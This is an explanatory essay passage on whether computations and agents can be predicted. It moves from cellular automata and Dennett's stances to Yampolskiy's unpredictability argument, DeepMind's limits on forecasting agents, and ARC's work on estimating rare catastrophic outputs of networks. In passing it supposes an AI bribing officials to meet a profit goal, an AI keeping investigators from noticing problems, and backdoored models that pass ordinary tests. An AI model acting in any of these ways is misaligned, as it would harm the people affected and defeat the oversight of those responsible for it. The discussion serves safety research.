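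The sixteen automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, which swap left with right or 0 with 1. The difficulty may lie in the search, because there are 2^(2^N) ways to map blocks of N cells to 0 or 1. That is 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, built each mapping one entry at a time and abandoned it as soon as it failed the test, so a laptop could search all mappings for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new cases in which one elementary automaton coarse-grains to another, many of them of the nearly empty kind, but none for the sixteen.

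Nobody knows how to prove that an automaton has no coarse-graining at any block size. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that larger blocks would work even for the sixteen automata they could not coarse-grain. At large enough block sizes, nearly all of the thousands of random automata they tested had some block that never appears. Such a block gives only the kind of forecast that Rule 110 allows, so Rule 30 may well have a coarse-graining that is useless.

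### Gliders and Dennett's three stances

Israeli and Goldenfeld required their coarse rules to be right every time, but in everyday life people accept rules that sometimes fail. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. He imagines two people betting on the next item in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in the noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate for longer. Both can make money, and neither has to be wrong about which patterns the data contain.

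Dennett's main example is the Game of Life. A glider is a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An observer can predict its movement by applying the rule to every cell at every step, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. This method is always accurate but slow.

An observer who takes the *design stance* treats the glider as an object that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The observer can then predict with a single division that after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal. The prediction fails if something gets in the way, such as an eater, a pattern that can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself.

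An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats a system as an agent that has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so someone could in principle build a chess computer in it. Dennett quotes an estimate that a pattern containing a universal computer would need about 10^13 cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. An observer who realised that the flickering dots were playing chess could base a prediction on which move a good player would make, instead of updating trillions of cells over and over.

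The intentional stance saves a great deal of work, but its predictions are much less exact. Dennett remarks that in chess it can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves. If a player has thirty legal moves each turn, three remain, so over ten turns there are 3^10, or about 59,000, possible sequences of that player's moves. When the stances disagree, the physical stance is right, but it requires too much calculation for almost anyone to use.

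According to Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system. List, who quotes this passage, expects many readers to feel that it leaves too much to the observer. A forecaster doesn't have to settle that dispute, because a prediction made by assuming that a chess program has goals can come true even if the program has none.

In another of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both have predicted her behaviour well for a long time, and both put their occasional mistakes down to noise. Now Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Even if there is one, we can't tell from their records. Their success in predicting everyday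 choices, such as what she orders for dinner, may not show which of them to trust on a question this serious.

### Knowing who will win

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, and an unknown "Mr G". A spectator who plays badly can't predict Kasparov's moves, but can confidently predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov has won. The spectator can predict this because they know Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

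The Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, puts a number on this confidence. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 400 points this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. For a lead of 800 points the expected score is 0.99.

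If the spectator has an even chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, the chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in a trillion. Yet the spectator can forecast the result from the two players' ratings alone, and the forecast becomes more reliable as the stronger player improves.

Unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable outcome without any intelligence. A reader in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a coin: nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of a thousand tosses will come up heads. Kasparov's wins are predictable for a different reason, which is that he responds to setbacks. If he loses a pawn, he changes his plan and keeps trying to win. If the first hundred tosses all come up heads, later tosses don't compensate, so the expected number of heads rises from 500 to 550. A forecast based on goals can therefore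 stay accurate after surprises that would throw off a forecast based on averages, provided that the agent is skilful enough to recover from them.

The forecaster also needs to know what the agent is able to do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice knows this because the program can only output moves, however good it is at chess.

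### Whether anyone can predict a smarter agent

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could imagine technology millions of years ahead, but not what minds greater than their own would do with it. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this thought into a proof that no one can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, even if its final goals are known. He repeated the proof a year later in *On Controllability of AI*. It has four steps:

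1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Step 3 fails if the person can run a copy of the program. A novice who runs a copy of a chess program can predict all its moves, and can beat a grandmaster by playing them, while still being bad at chess. So the argument applies only to people who predict by thinking, without running a copy. Even then it needs a time limit, because Turing's clerk could follow the superintelligence's program with pencil and paper and eventually reach the same decisions, perhaps after billions of years.

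With those conditions added, the argument is reasonable, but its conclusion is weak. If nobody can predict all of an agent's decisions, it follows only that each person will get at least one wrong. Yampolskiy seems to accept this, because the title of the published version, as listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), contains the phrase "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", and he writes that people may be able to make statistical predictions that are better than chance.

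A weaker chess player can often predict a stronger one's move perfectly. When a grandmaster is in check and has only one legal reply, a beginner who knows the rules can foresee it. For safety, it matters which decisions are unpredictable. Few people would mind being unable to predict the wording of an AI's next poem, but many would want to know whether it will ever help someone make a nerve gas. The proof gives no evidence either way about whether people can predict that decision.

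Pessimists have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the proof. Outside chess, the way an agent reaches its goal may matter more than whether it does, whereas a chess spectator cares only about the result, and the rules allow nothing worse than a lost game. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Suppose a company tells a very capable AI to double its profits. The directors may correctly predict that profits will double without predicting that the AI will bribe officials to do it. If the goal is as vague as "make the world better", they can't even be sure what success would look like.

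Thinking hard about the possible methods in advance may not help. Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that Yampolskiy quotes, points out that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of people in the twentieth, although both groups were human. A smarter agent may use facts that nobody else knows, so people might not recognise a successful plan even if they saw it. Arbital describes this as especially likely when the plan involves human psychology, which is complicated and has often been exploited in new ways that surprised people.

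Other writers think much would remain predictable. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggests starting with what the laws of physics exclude. For example, Arbital's contributors say chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry. They add that observers can sometimes recognise a purpose without knowing the final goal. People who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for.

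Nick Bostrom made a more ambitious forecast, arguing that superintelligent beings would be able to make the world match their values, and that people would create these beings and could influence their values. To predict the distant future, one might therefore only need to know what the creators would value. But this assumes that the creators succeed in giving the beings the intended values.

Physical limits are a firmer basis for prediction, but they are very wide. An AI that can't turn lead into gold can still deceive people or break into their computers. Engineers can set much narrower limits by restricting what the AI can do, as in the city whose traffic AI can only send requests to a simple program that controls the lights. The lights stay safe whatever the AI requests, so Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible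 forever. But an AI that is useful because it can do almost anything can't be restricted so tightly, so the pessimists' worry about its methods remains.

### Predicting choices in a new situation

Everyone knows Kasparov is trying to win, and the rules of chess don't change between games. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind ask how much knowing an agent's goal helps predict its behaviour when the situation changes. They study an observer who knows what an AI is trying to maximise and has seen how every available option turns out in familiar conditions.

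They assume that the AI has a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and always picks the option with the best average outcome under that model. They also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each option in familiar conditions are correct. The observer can't see the world model, and many models may fit the same observations. Which option is best may depend on the model once the conditions change.

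An AI is *weakly predictable* in the new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one option because it would not be best under any world model that fits the observations. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every option but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are two options. With ten options, weak predictability may leave nine possible, but it could still be valuable if the excluded option is the dangerous one.

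In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. It has learned exactly how often each one works. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Out of every hundred patients in the original data, forty were at that level without the drug. Twenty of those forty do well on treatment A, and all forty do well on treatment B.

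The other sixty patients had a different blood pressure. The data show how they respond to each treatment at that pressure, but not how they would respond if the drug changed it. They may differ from the forty in hidden ways, such as general fitness, so the AI need not expect them to respond similarly. Its beliefs about them could be anything from no successes to sixty:

| Treatment | Successes among the forty | Successes the AI may expect among the sixty | Total out of a hundred |
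|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 to 60 | 20 to 80 |
| B | 40 | 0 to 60 | 40 to 100 |

In the worst case for B, the AI expects B to help 40 patients in a hundred and A to help 80, a difference of −0.4. In the worst case for A, it expects A to help 20 and B to help 100, a difference of −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other one helped more patients even in its own worst case, which would make the difference positive. Both differences are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

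Bellot and colleagues confirm this with two complete world models that fit the data equally well. In one, B would help 80 of every 100 patients taking the second drug, and A would help only 20. In the other, A would help 80 and B only 40. An observer who has watched the AI treat a million of the original patients still can't tell which model it uses.

Their first theorem gives the general condition. Let p_A be the share of cases that were already in the new condition when the AI used option A, and let u_A be the average result in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Define p_B and u_B similarly for option B. If the AI has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out A in favour of B exactly when

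u_B p_B > u_A p_A + (1 − p_A).

The left side is B's result if all the unseen cases go as badly as possible, and the right side is A's result if they all go as well as possible. For the medical AI, the left side is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails by the same 0.4 as before.

The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common in the old data. Suppose ninety of every hundred patients in the old data had the relevant blood pressure, and the treatments worked as well for them as for the forty. A would then help between 45 and 55 patients and B between 90 and 100, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. If the new situation never occurred in the old data, the observer has no basis for a prediction.

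Prediction is harder if the AI knows that something has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any option, whatever the data. Some information about the change can help, but not always enough. In one version of the example, the AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have the relevant blood pressure, compared with 40% before. Even if the AI knows the new percentage, their method can't rule out either treatment.

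More knowledge can narrow the range. If the AI has also learned from experiments that changed some of the relevant conditions, its beliefs have to fit those results too. Causal knowledge can also help. Suppose the AI and the observer both know that the patients' original blood pressure had nothing to do with any hidden difference between them. The sixty should then respond like the forty, so the AI would expect A to help half of all patients and B to help all of them, and would choose B.

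Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, the two worst cases in the example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. The AI may also have learned a goal that differs from the one its developers measure. If the AI's own idea of health agrees at least 90% of the time when the developers' test shows a patient is healthy, the guaranteed limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both limits are −1, and the observed behaviour gives no information about the AI's choice.

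Some questions about motives can't be answered by observing behaviour, even when the situation stays the same. One definition of fairness requires that a person would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different group, for example if a woman applying for a loan had been a man. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour can never show whether it believes its decisions are fair in this sense. The data contain only what happened to the woman, so the AI could believe anything about what would have happened if she had been a man.

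These are limits on what an observer can guarantee. A bettor could still reasonably expect the medical AI to choose B, since choosing B could mean anything from 40 fewer successes to 80 more. The calculation also gives full weight to strange world models that no real AI may ever learn. But the observer starts with advantages that people rarely have with real systems, such as knowing the AI's exact goal and knowing that the AI always acts on it. Even so, the observer, like Brown and Jones, may have several accounts that fit everything the agent has done but lead to different predictions about what it will do next.

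The doctors could give the AI some invented patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it picks. That works for any change they think of in advance. For other changes, they would have to look inside the AI, because its code or weights already determine what it would choose for patients nobody has thought of.

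## Estimating outputs from the code without running it

Nobody has computed the value of Rule 30's central column at step 10^30, and simulating the rule that far would take about 10^60 cell updates. Most people who knew the rule would bet on the value at even odds, because about half of the known values are 1s and the sequence has no known pattern.

The standard theory of probability does not allow this doubt. Under the theory, if A logically implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The rule and the starting row logically imply the value at step 10^30. Anyone who is certain of them must therefore give the correct value a probability of 1 and the other value 0, so the even bet is a mistake by this standard.

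The usual argument for the rules of probability is that if someone's odds break them, an opponent can offer a set of bets that is sure to lose that person money. To do this with a program's output, the opponent would have to bet on the correct value, so he would first have to find out what it is. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out the difficulty in 1967. The theory implies that a person betting on a remote digit of π should calculate it first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

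The statistician I. J. Good argued that a probability can change through thinking alone, without new evidence. In 1977 he called such probabilities "dynamic" and gave the example of a chess computer. By looking one move further ahead, the program may raise its estimate of White's chances from 50% to 70%, although the position on the board is the same. The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying to Savage in 1967, changed the rule that B must be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. In his version, this is required only if the person knows that A implies B.

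Both proposals allow people to be unsure of a calculation, but neither settles how unsure they should be. Someone could be 99% confident of a 1 at every uncomputed step of Rule 30 without breaking any of Hacking's rules, though they would probably be wrong about half the time.

### A market in unproved statements

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley proposed a standard for judging such beliefs. They imagined a market with a share for every mathematical statement. Each share pays £1 if its statement is true, so a price of 30p means the market gives the statement a 30% probability. A separate program searches for proofs and reports any it has found each day.

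A trader is any betting strategy that a polynomial-time program can carry out. One trader might buy shares in "the central column is 1 at step n" when they cost less than 40p, buying more the cheaper they are. If half the values are 1s, this trader pays less than 40p for shares worth 50p on average. If the price stays well below 40p, the trader's profits will grow without limit.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Some statements may never be proved or disproved, so the definition covers every value a trader's shares could have given the proofs so far.

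Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set prices that meet this criterion. On day n, it takes the first n traders in a list of all possible ones, limits how much each can lose, and pools their orders. It then searches for prices at which the pool can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because traders have to change their orders gradually as prices move. For the same reason, Simon's pollster can find a forecast that comes true.

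In the long run, these prices settle to values that obey the ordinary rules of probability. If a fast program can list a series of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches £1 as n grows, even if its shortest proof is far too long for anyone to have found by then. So if every program in such a series eventually halts, the price of the statement that the nth program halts also approaches £1, long before anyone could finish running it. If 30% of the statements in a series are true and no fast method can tell which, their prices approach 30p. So if the two values in Rule 30's central column are equally common and no fast method can predict them, the price of a bet on either value will approach 50p.

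This is consistent with the halting theorem, because the market can make any finite number of mistakes about a series, and nobody can tell when it has made the last one. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its price settles strictly between zero and £1.

The long-run guarantees are little help with any particular forecast. If someone replaced the prices for the first million days with nonsense, the market would still meet the criterion, because traders could make only a limited profit in that time. The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It checks combinations of true and false for the statements on sale, and fifty statements have about 10^15 combinations. Logical induction shows that someone can hold reasonable beliefs about outputs that nobody has computed, but developers can't use it to predict how a particular program will behave next week.

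### Estimates that assume independence

Mathematicians often get a usable estimate from a heuristic argument, which fills the gaps in a calculation with plausible assumptions. The coin-toss estimate of Antihydra's chance of halting is an example. Many such arguments treat two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, named this assumption the presumption of independence.

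Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. One part of the circuit returns 1 if inputs 1 and 2 are both 1, another part does the same for inputs 2 and 3, and the circuit returns 1 if both parts do. This happens only when all three inputs are 1, which is an eighth of the time. Each part returns 1 a quarter of the time, so an estimate that treated the parts as independent would be a sixteenth. That estimate is too low because both parts use input 2. Someone who notices the shared input can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

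ARC wants to estimate the average output of a neural network in this way, and it measures success against sampling. If someone runs a program on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. With a variance of 1 and 10,000 runs, for example, the typical error is 0.01. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that for every type of program there is an estimator that does at least as well. The estimator receives the program's code or weights and an explanation of their structure, which can't be much longer than the weights themselves. It has to meet three conditions for every N:

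1. It takes no longer than N runs of the program would, up to a constant factor.
2. Its expected squared error is no larger than that of N random samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

ARC uses "mechanistic", which has no formal definition, for estimates deduced from a program's structure rather than inferred from a sample of its behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a program's average output is 0, but the program outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tested. Someone relying on the sample would conclude that the average is about 1, while a mechanistic estimator counts only the hundred cases checked. If there are 2^n possible inputs, it returns 100/2^n, which is practically 0 for large n, until there is an explanation that covers the rest.

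ARC thinks there is always an explanation to find. Suppose a circuit with a hundred input bits seems likely to return 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The cause may be a shared input, which an explanation can identify. Alternatively, only the first ten bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains that percentage, but an explanation can still show that the other ninety bits are irrelevant, so the estimator can check all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that the rest split evenly and still do slightly better than sampling.

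Another way to cheat is to write the average into the explanation. ARC therefore gives the program a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen contexts, because a short explanation can't list the average for every context.

The principle does not imply that there is a shortcut to a single output. If a program has no random input, one run gives the exact answer. An estimator that matches sampling must then be exact too, but it is allowed enough time to run the program once. The principle could therefore be true even if Rule 30 is irreducible.

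Using a program's structure saves computation when the event of interest is rare. Suppose a detector classifies an AI model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one random input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10^-18, so it would take about 10^18 random runs to observe this once. But someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately from about a million runs, or three million in all, and multiply the results.

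Three million runs is a bare minimum, because a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million runs, and the estimate would be zero if any of the three conditions never occurred. Ten times as many runs would still take very little compute, and the estimate would usually be right to within a factor of about two. The assumption of independence could cause a far larger error. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

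### Following averages through a random network

ARC first beat sampling by a wide margin on untrained neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix (a table) of weights and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. The weights are random, and so are the inputs, which follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average output of one network, given its weights.

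Their method, *cumulant propagation*, uses numbers called cumulants to summarise how the neurons' values vary over all inputs, and updates these numbers layer by layer. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much two neurons' values rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the real distribution departs from a Gaussian.

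A network with two inputs, x and y, is small enough to work through by hand. Its first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(y), and its output is ReLU(a − b).

1. At the start, both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.
2. ReLU gives a and b a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and a variance of about 0.341.
3. Subtracting b from a gives a mean of 0.399 − 0.399 = 0. The variances add up to 0.682.
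4. If a − b were Gaussian, the last ReLU would have a mean of √0.682 × 0.399, or about 0.329.

The true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high because a − b is not Gaussian. It is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to about 0.313.

In a wide network each neuron adds up hundreds of values, and such sums are usually much closer to Gaussian, so a few orders of cumulants are enough. The matrix step multiplies the cumulants of order k by k copies of the weight matrix, and it remains exact for any cumulants the method tracks. For the activation step, Wu and colleagues approximate the activation function with a series of polynomials and drop the smallest terms.

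Dropping terms works well for two different neurons, whose covariance is typically about 1/√n in a network n neurons wide, or 1/16 at width 256. Later terms in the series contain higher powers of this number, so they shrink quickly. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately and more precisely. When they removed this treatment and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

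Tracking cumulants up to order K at width n gives a squared error of roughly 1/n^K. At width 256 there are 256 averages, about 65,000 second-order cumulants and 17 million third-order ones, so each order takes far more computation than the last. For orders three and above, Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the cumulants that makes the calculation about n times faster.

Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε². Each run of a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer, so the total is about n²/ε². Cumulant propagation takes about n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for very wide networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, provided ε² is no larger than about 1/n². At width 256, this means a typical error of at most about 1/256, which sampling would need at least 65,000 runs to reach. For rougher estimates, they proved only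 that their method matches sampling.

They then tested networks of width 256 with ReLU, which is not a polynomial. To find the true averages, they ran about 17 billion samples through each network. With four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases it reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

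These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, since ARC has not seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

### Rare outputs

If an event has probability p, an estimate from N samples is typically off by about √(p/N). Once p falls below 1/N, this error is larger than p itself, so guessing zero is more accurate. In 2025 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared methods for estimating such small probabilities more accurately, a problem they called *low probability estimation*. They tried to estimate how often small language models would choose a particular rare word next.

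One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the model produce the rare word, then corrects the estimate for having favoured those inputs. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extends it to values not seen on those inputs. Both methods outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. But importance sampling depends on finding examples, so it would be less useful for a model that misbehaves only on an input that nobody can find.

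Wilson Wu and colleagues tried cumulant propagation on a similar problem. They changed the last activation in a random network to return 1 when its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a probability. Their method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. Even for probabilities of about one in 570,000, a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695, its typical error was under 30%. It beat the other methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

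A developer could also train a network to reduce such an estimate. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using sampled inputs, so a disaster that never appears in the sample doesn't affect the weights. Wu and colleagues tested training on their estimates by using them to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### A contest with sampling

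In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. A counter limits how much arithmetic the program can do. Sampling is allowed, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicts that the best possible algorithms would not use it at all.

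Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget of 2.72 × 10^11 operations, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling.

Some of these methods also used a good deal of mathematics. In the contest's networks, doubling every input doubles the output, so a formula can account for the input's length and only its direction needs sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random directions with a fixed set, spread out evenly by a geometric construction, and scored 4.2 times better than a plain sampling reference. The directions were the same for every network, so the method used each network's weights only to run it.

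*A technique census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, collects the published methods, including several that combined sampling with analysis. One team used a quick calculation to find neurons that were almost always on or almost always off, then sampled the uncertain ones. Another contestant estimated the average activations in the sixth layer analytically, compared them with the sampled activations, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This improved the result by a factor of 2.39 on networks not used to tune the method.

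Pure cumulant propagation did badly because the networks were 32 layers deep. With random weights of this kind, an error in a neuron's estimated average passes to the next layer at nearly full size, so errors accumulate. According to the census, the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

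The census covers only what contestants chose to publish. The leaders on the public leaderboard had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published methods, and by mid-August they had not explained how. AIcrowd's reference values come from a very large number of sample runs and have small random errors, which an entry could match by chance or on purpose. AIcrowd therefore planned to award the prizes based on results on networks that no contestant had seen.

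Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's prediction, at least for networks this deep. It is weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, because a few weeks of competition can't show that no good mechanistic method exists.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. L/n fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks of their paper. For third-order cumulants (K = 3), the conjectured bound is therefore 512 times smaller. AIcrowd closed submissions on 17 October, and a contestant's post on its forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November. If an analytical method wins under these conditions,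 that would support Wu and colleagues' theory of width and depth, but it would not overturn the Phase 1 result for deep, narrow networks.

### A stronger conjecture that failed

ARC also tried to replace the word "mechanistic" with a precise criterion. The squared error of sampling falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as the number of samples grows, and these numbers add up to infinity. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always make the corresponding sum finite, which would require slightly better performance than sampling. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with this property and hoped that they would be mechanistic.

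Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts how often the estimator looks up parts of the input, and makes the main version very likely false. They had found estimators with finite sums for some problems, such as estimating the share of settings that satisfy a random list of logical conditions, but the counterexample shows that this improvement isn't always possible.

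The matching sampling principle still stands, because it requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues lowered their confidence in it only slightly. But nobody can prove or refute the principle without a definition of "mechanistic", and a critic may reasonably wonder what evidence would make ARC give it up. Beating random sampling is too loose a test of whether an estimator is mechanistic, because running the program on evenly spread inputs often does that too.

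### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. People have eventually found one in essentially every case, such as when simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table or a search method succeeds far more often than expected. Christiano thinks neural networks are much more complex but not different in kind, and that this bet is very likely to succeed.

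The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Training finds a network's weights by adjusting them a little at a time, and ARC hopes that a similar process running alongside it could build the explanation. If finding the explanation took as much computation as finding the weights, the total computation would double. Christiano puts the chance of winning this bet at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

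The history of mathematics supports the first bet better than the second. Mathematicians have explained many surprising patterns, but some explanations took centuries, and people remember the solved cases more easily than the patterns they gave up on. The Collatz conjecture, for example, is easy to discover with pencil and paper but still unproved. Christiano's bet is a little safer than this suggests, because he needs accurate estimates rather than proofs, and the coin-toss estimate for Antihydra took little work.

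The largest gap is between random networks and trained ones. Cumulant propagation assumes that high-order relationships between neurons are small, but training can make some of them important. For example, three neurons can be unrelated when compared two at a time, even though the values of any two determine the third. Covariances don't measure this relationship, and a trained network may rely on it. ARC compares random networks to the first step of a proof by induction, and each step of training to the step that carries the proof forward. It expects the training steps to be much harder to handle. Christiano told a commenter that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

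*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to close the gap. Software would monitor a model's training, detect structure as it appears, and turn it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would then calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model to reduce that probability without needing any examples of the failure.

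This plan requires a record of the training. The bank that buys a loan model from an outside firm has the weights but no record of how the firm chose them, so it can't use the method to find a backdoor. The estimator also can't always check the advice it receives. If a developer gets an estimate of one in 10^18, neither sampling nor a proof checker can confirm it. The developer would have to trust the estimate based on the method's accuracy for events common enough to count.

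A person might not understand even a correct explanation. ARC expects the explanation to be as large as the network and possibly as hard to read. For a chess program, it should let someone estimate the chance of winning from a position without playing any games, but it wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess. One commenter asked how this would reveal that a program had stopped trying to win. Christiano answered that the estimator would never show what the program was trying to do, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall.

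Another commenter objected that whether an AI does what people want depends on the people and the circumstances as well as on its computation. The same act can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and you can't tell which from the weights. Christiano would estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. He concedes that this fails if an AI could prevent the investigators from noticing, and that the problem needs more philosophical work.

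The estimator also needs a description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues' networks receive random numbers from a known formula, but an AI agent receives messages from people, who are partly responding to what the agent has said. ARC suggests using a generative model, like the one that produced taxiway images for the aircraft verifier, to turn random numbers into realistic inputs for the network. Estimating how often a support agent will mishandle a refund over the next month would require that model to simulate the customers, including how they react when the agent refuses.

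## Forecasting the conduct of AI models from tests

Nobody can yet work out from a large language model's weights how often it will misbehave, so developers run the model on test inputs and count the failures. Suppose a company runs its support agent on 10,000 test disputes and the agent never mishandles a refund. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. After N runs without a failure, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

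A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The company would need three billion clean runs to lower the bound to one in a billion. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the company can't tell that from the count. The rule also holds only if the test disputes are like the ones real customers will bring, and a model with a backdoor can pass any number of ordinary tests.

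### Prompts that almost work

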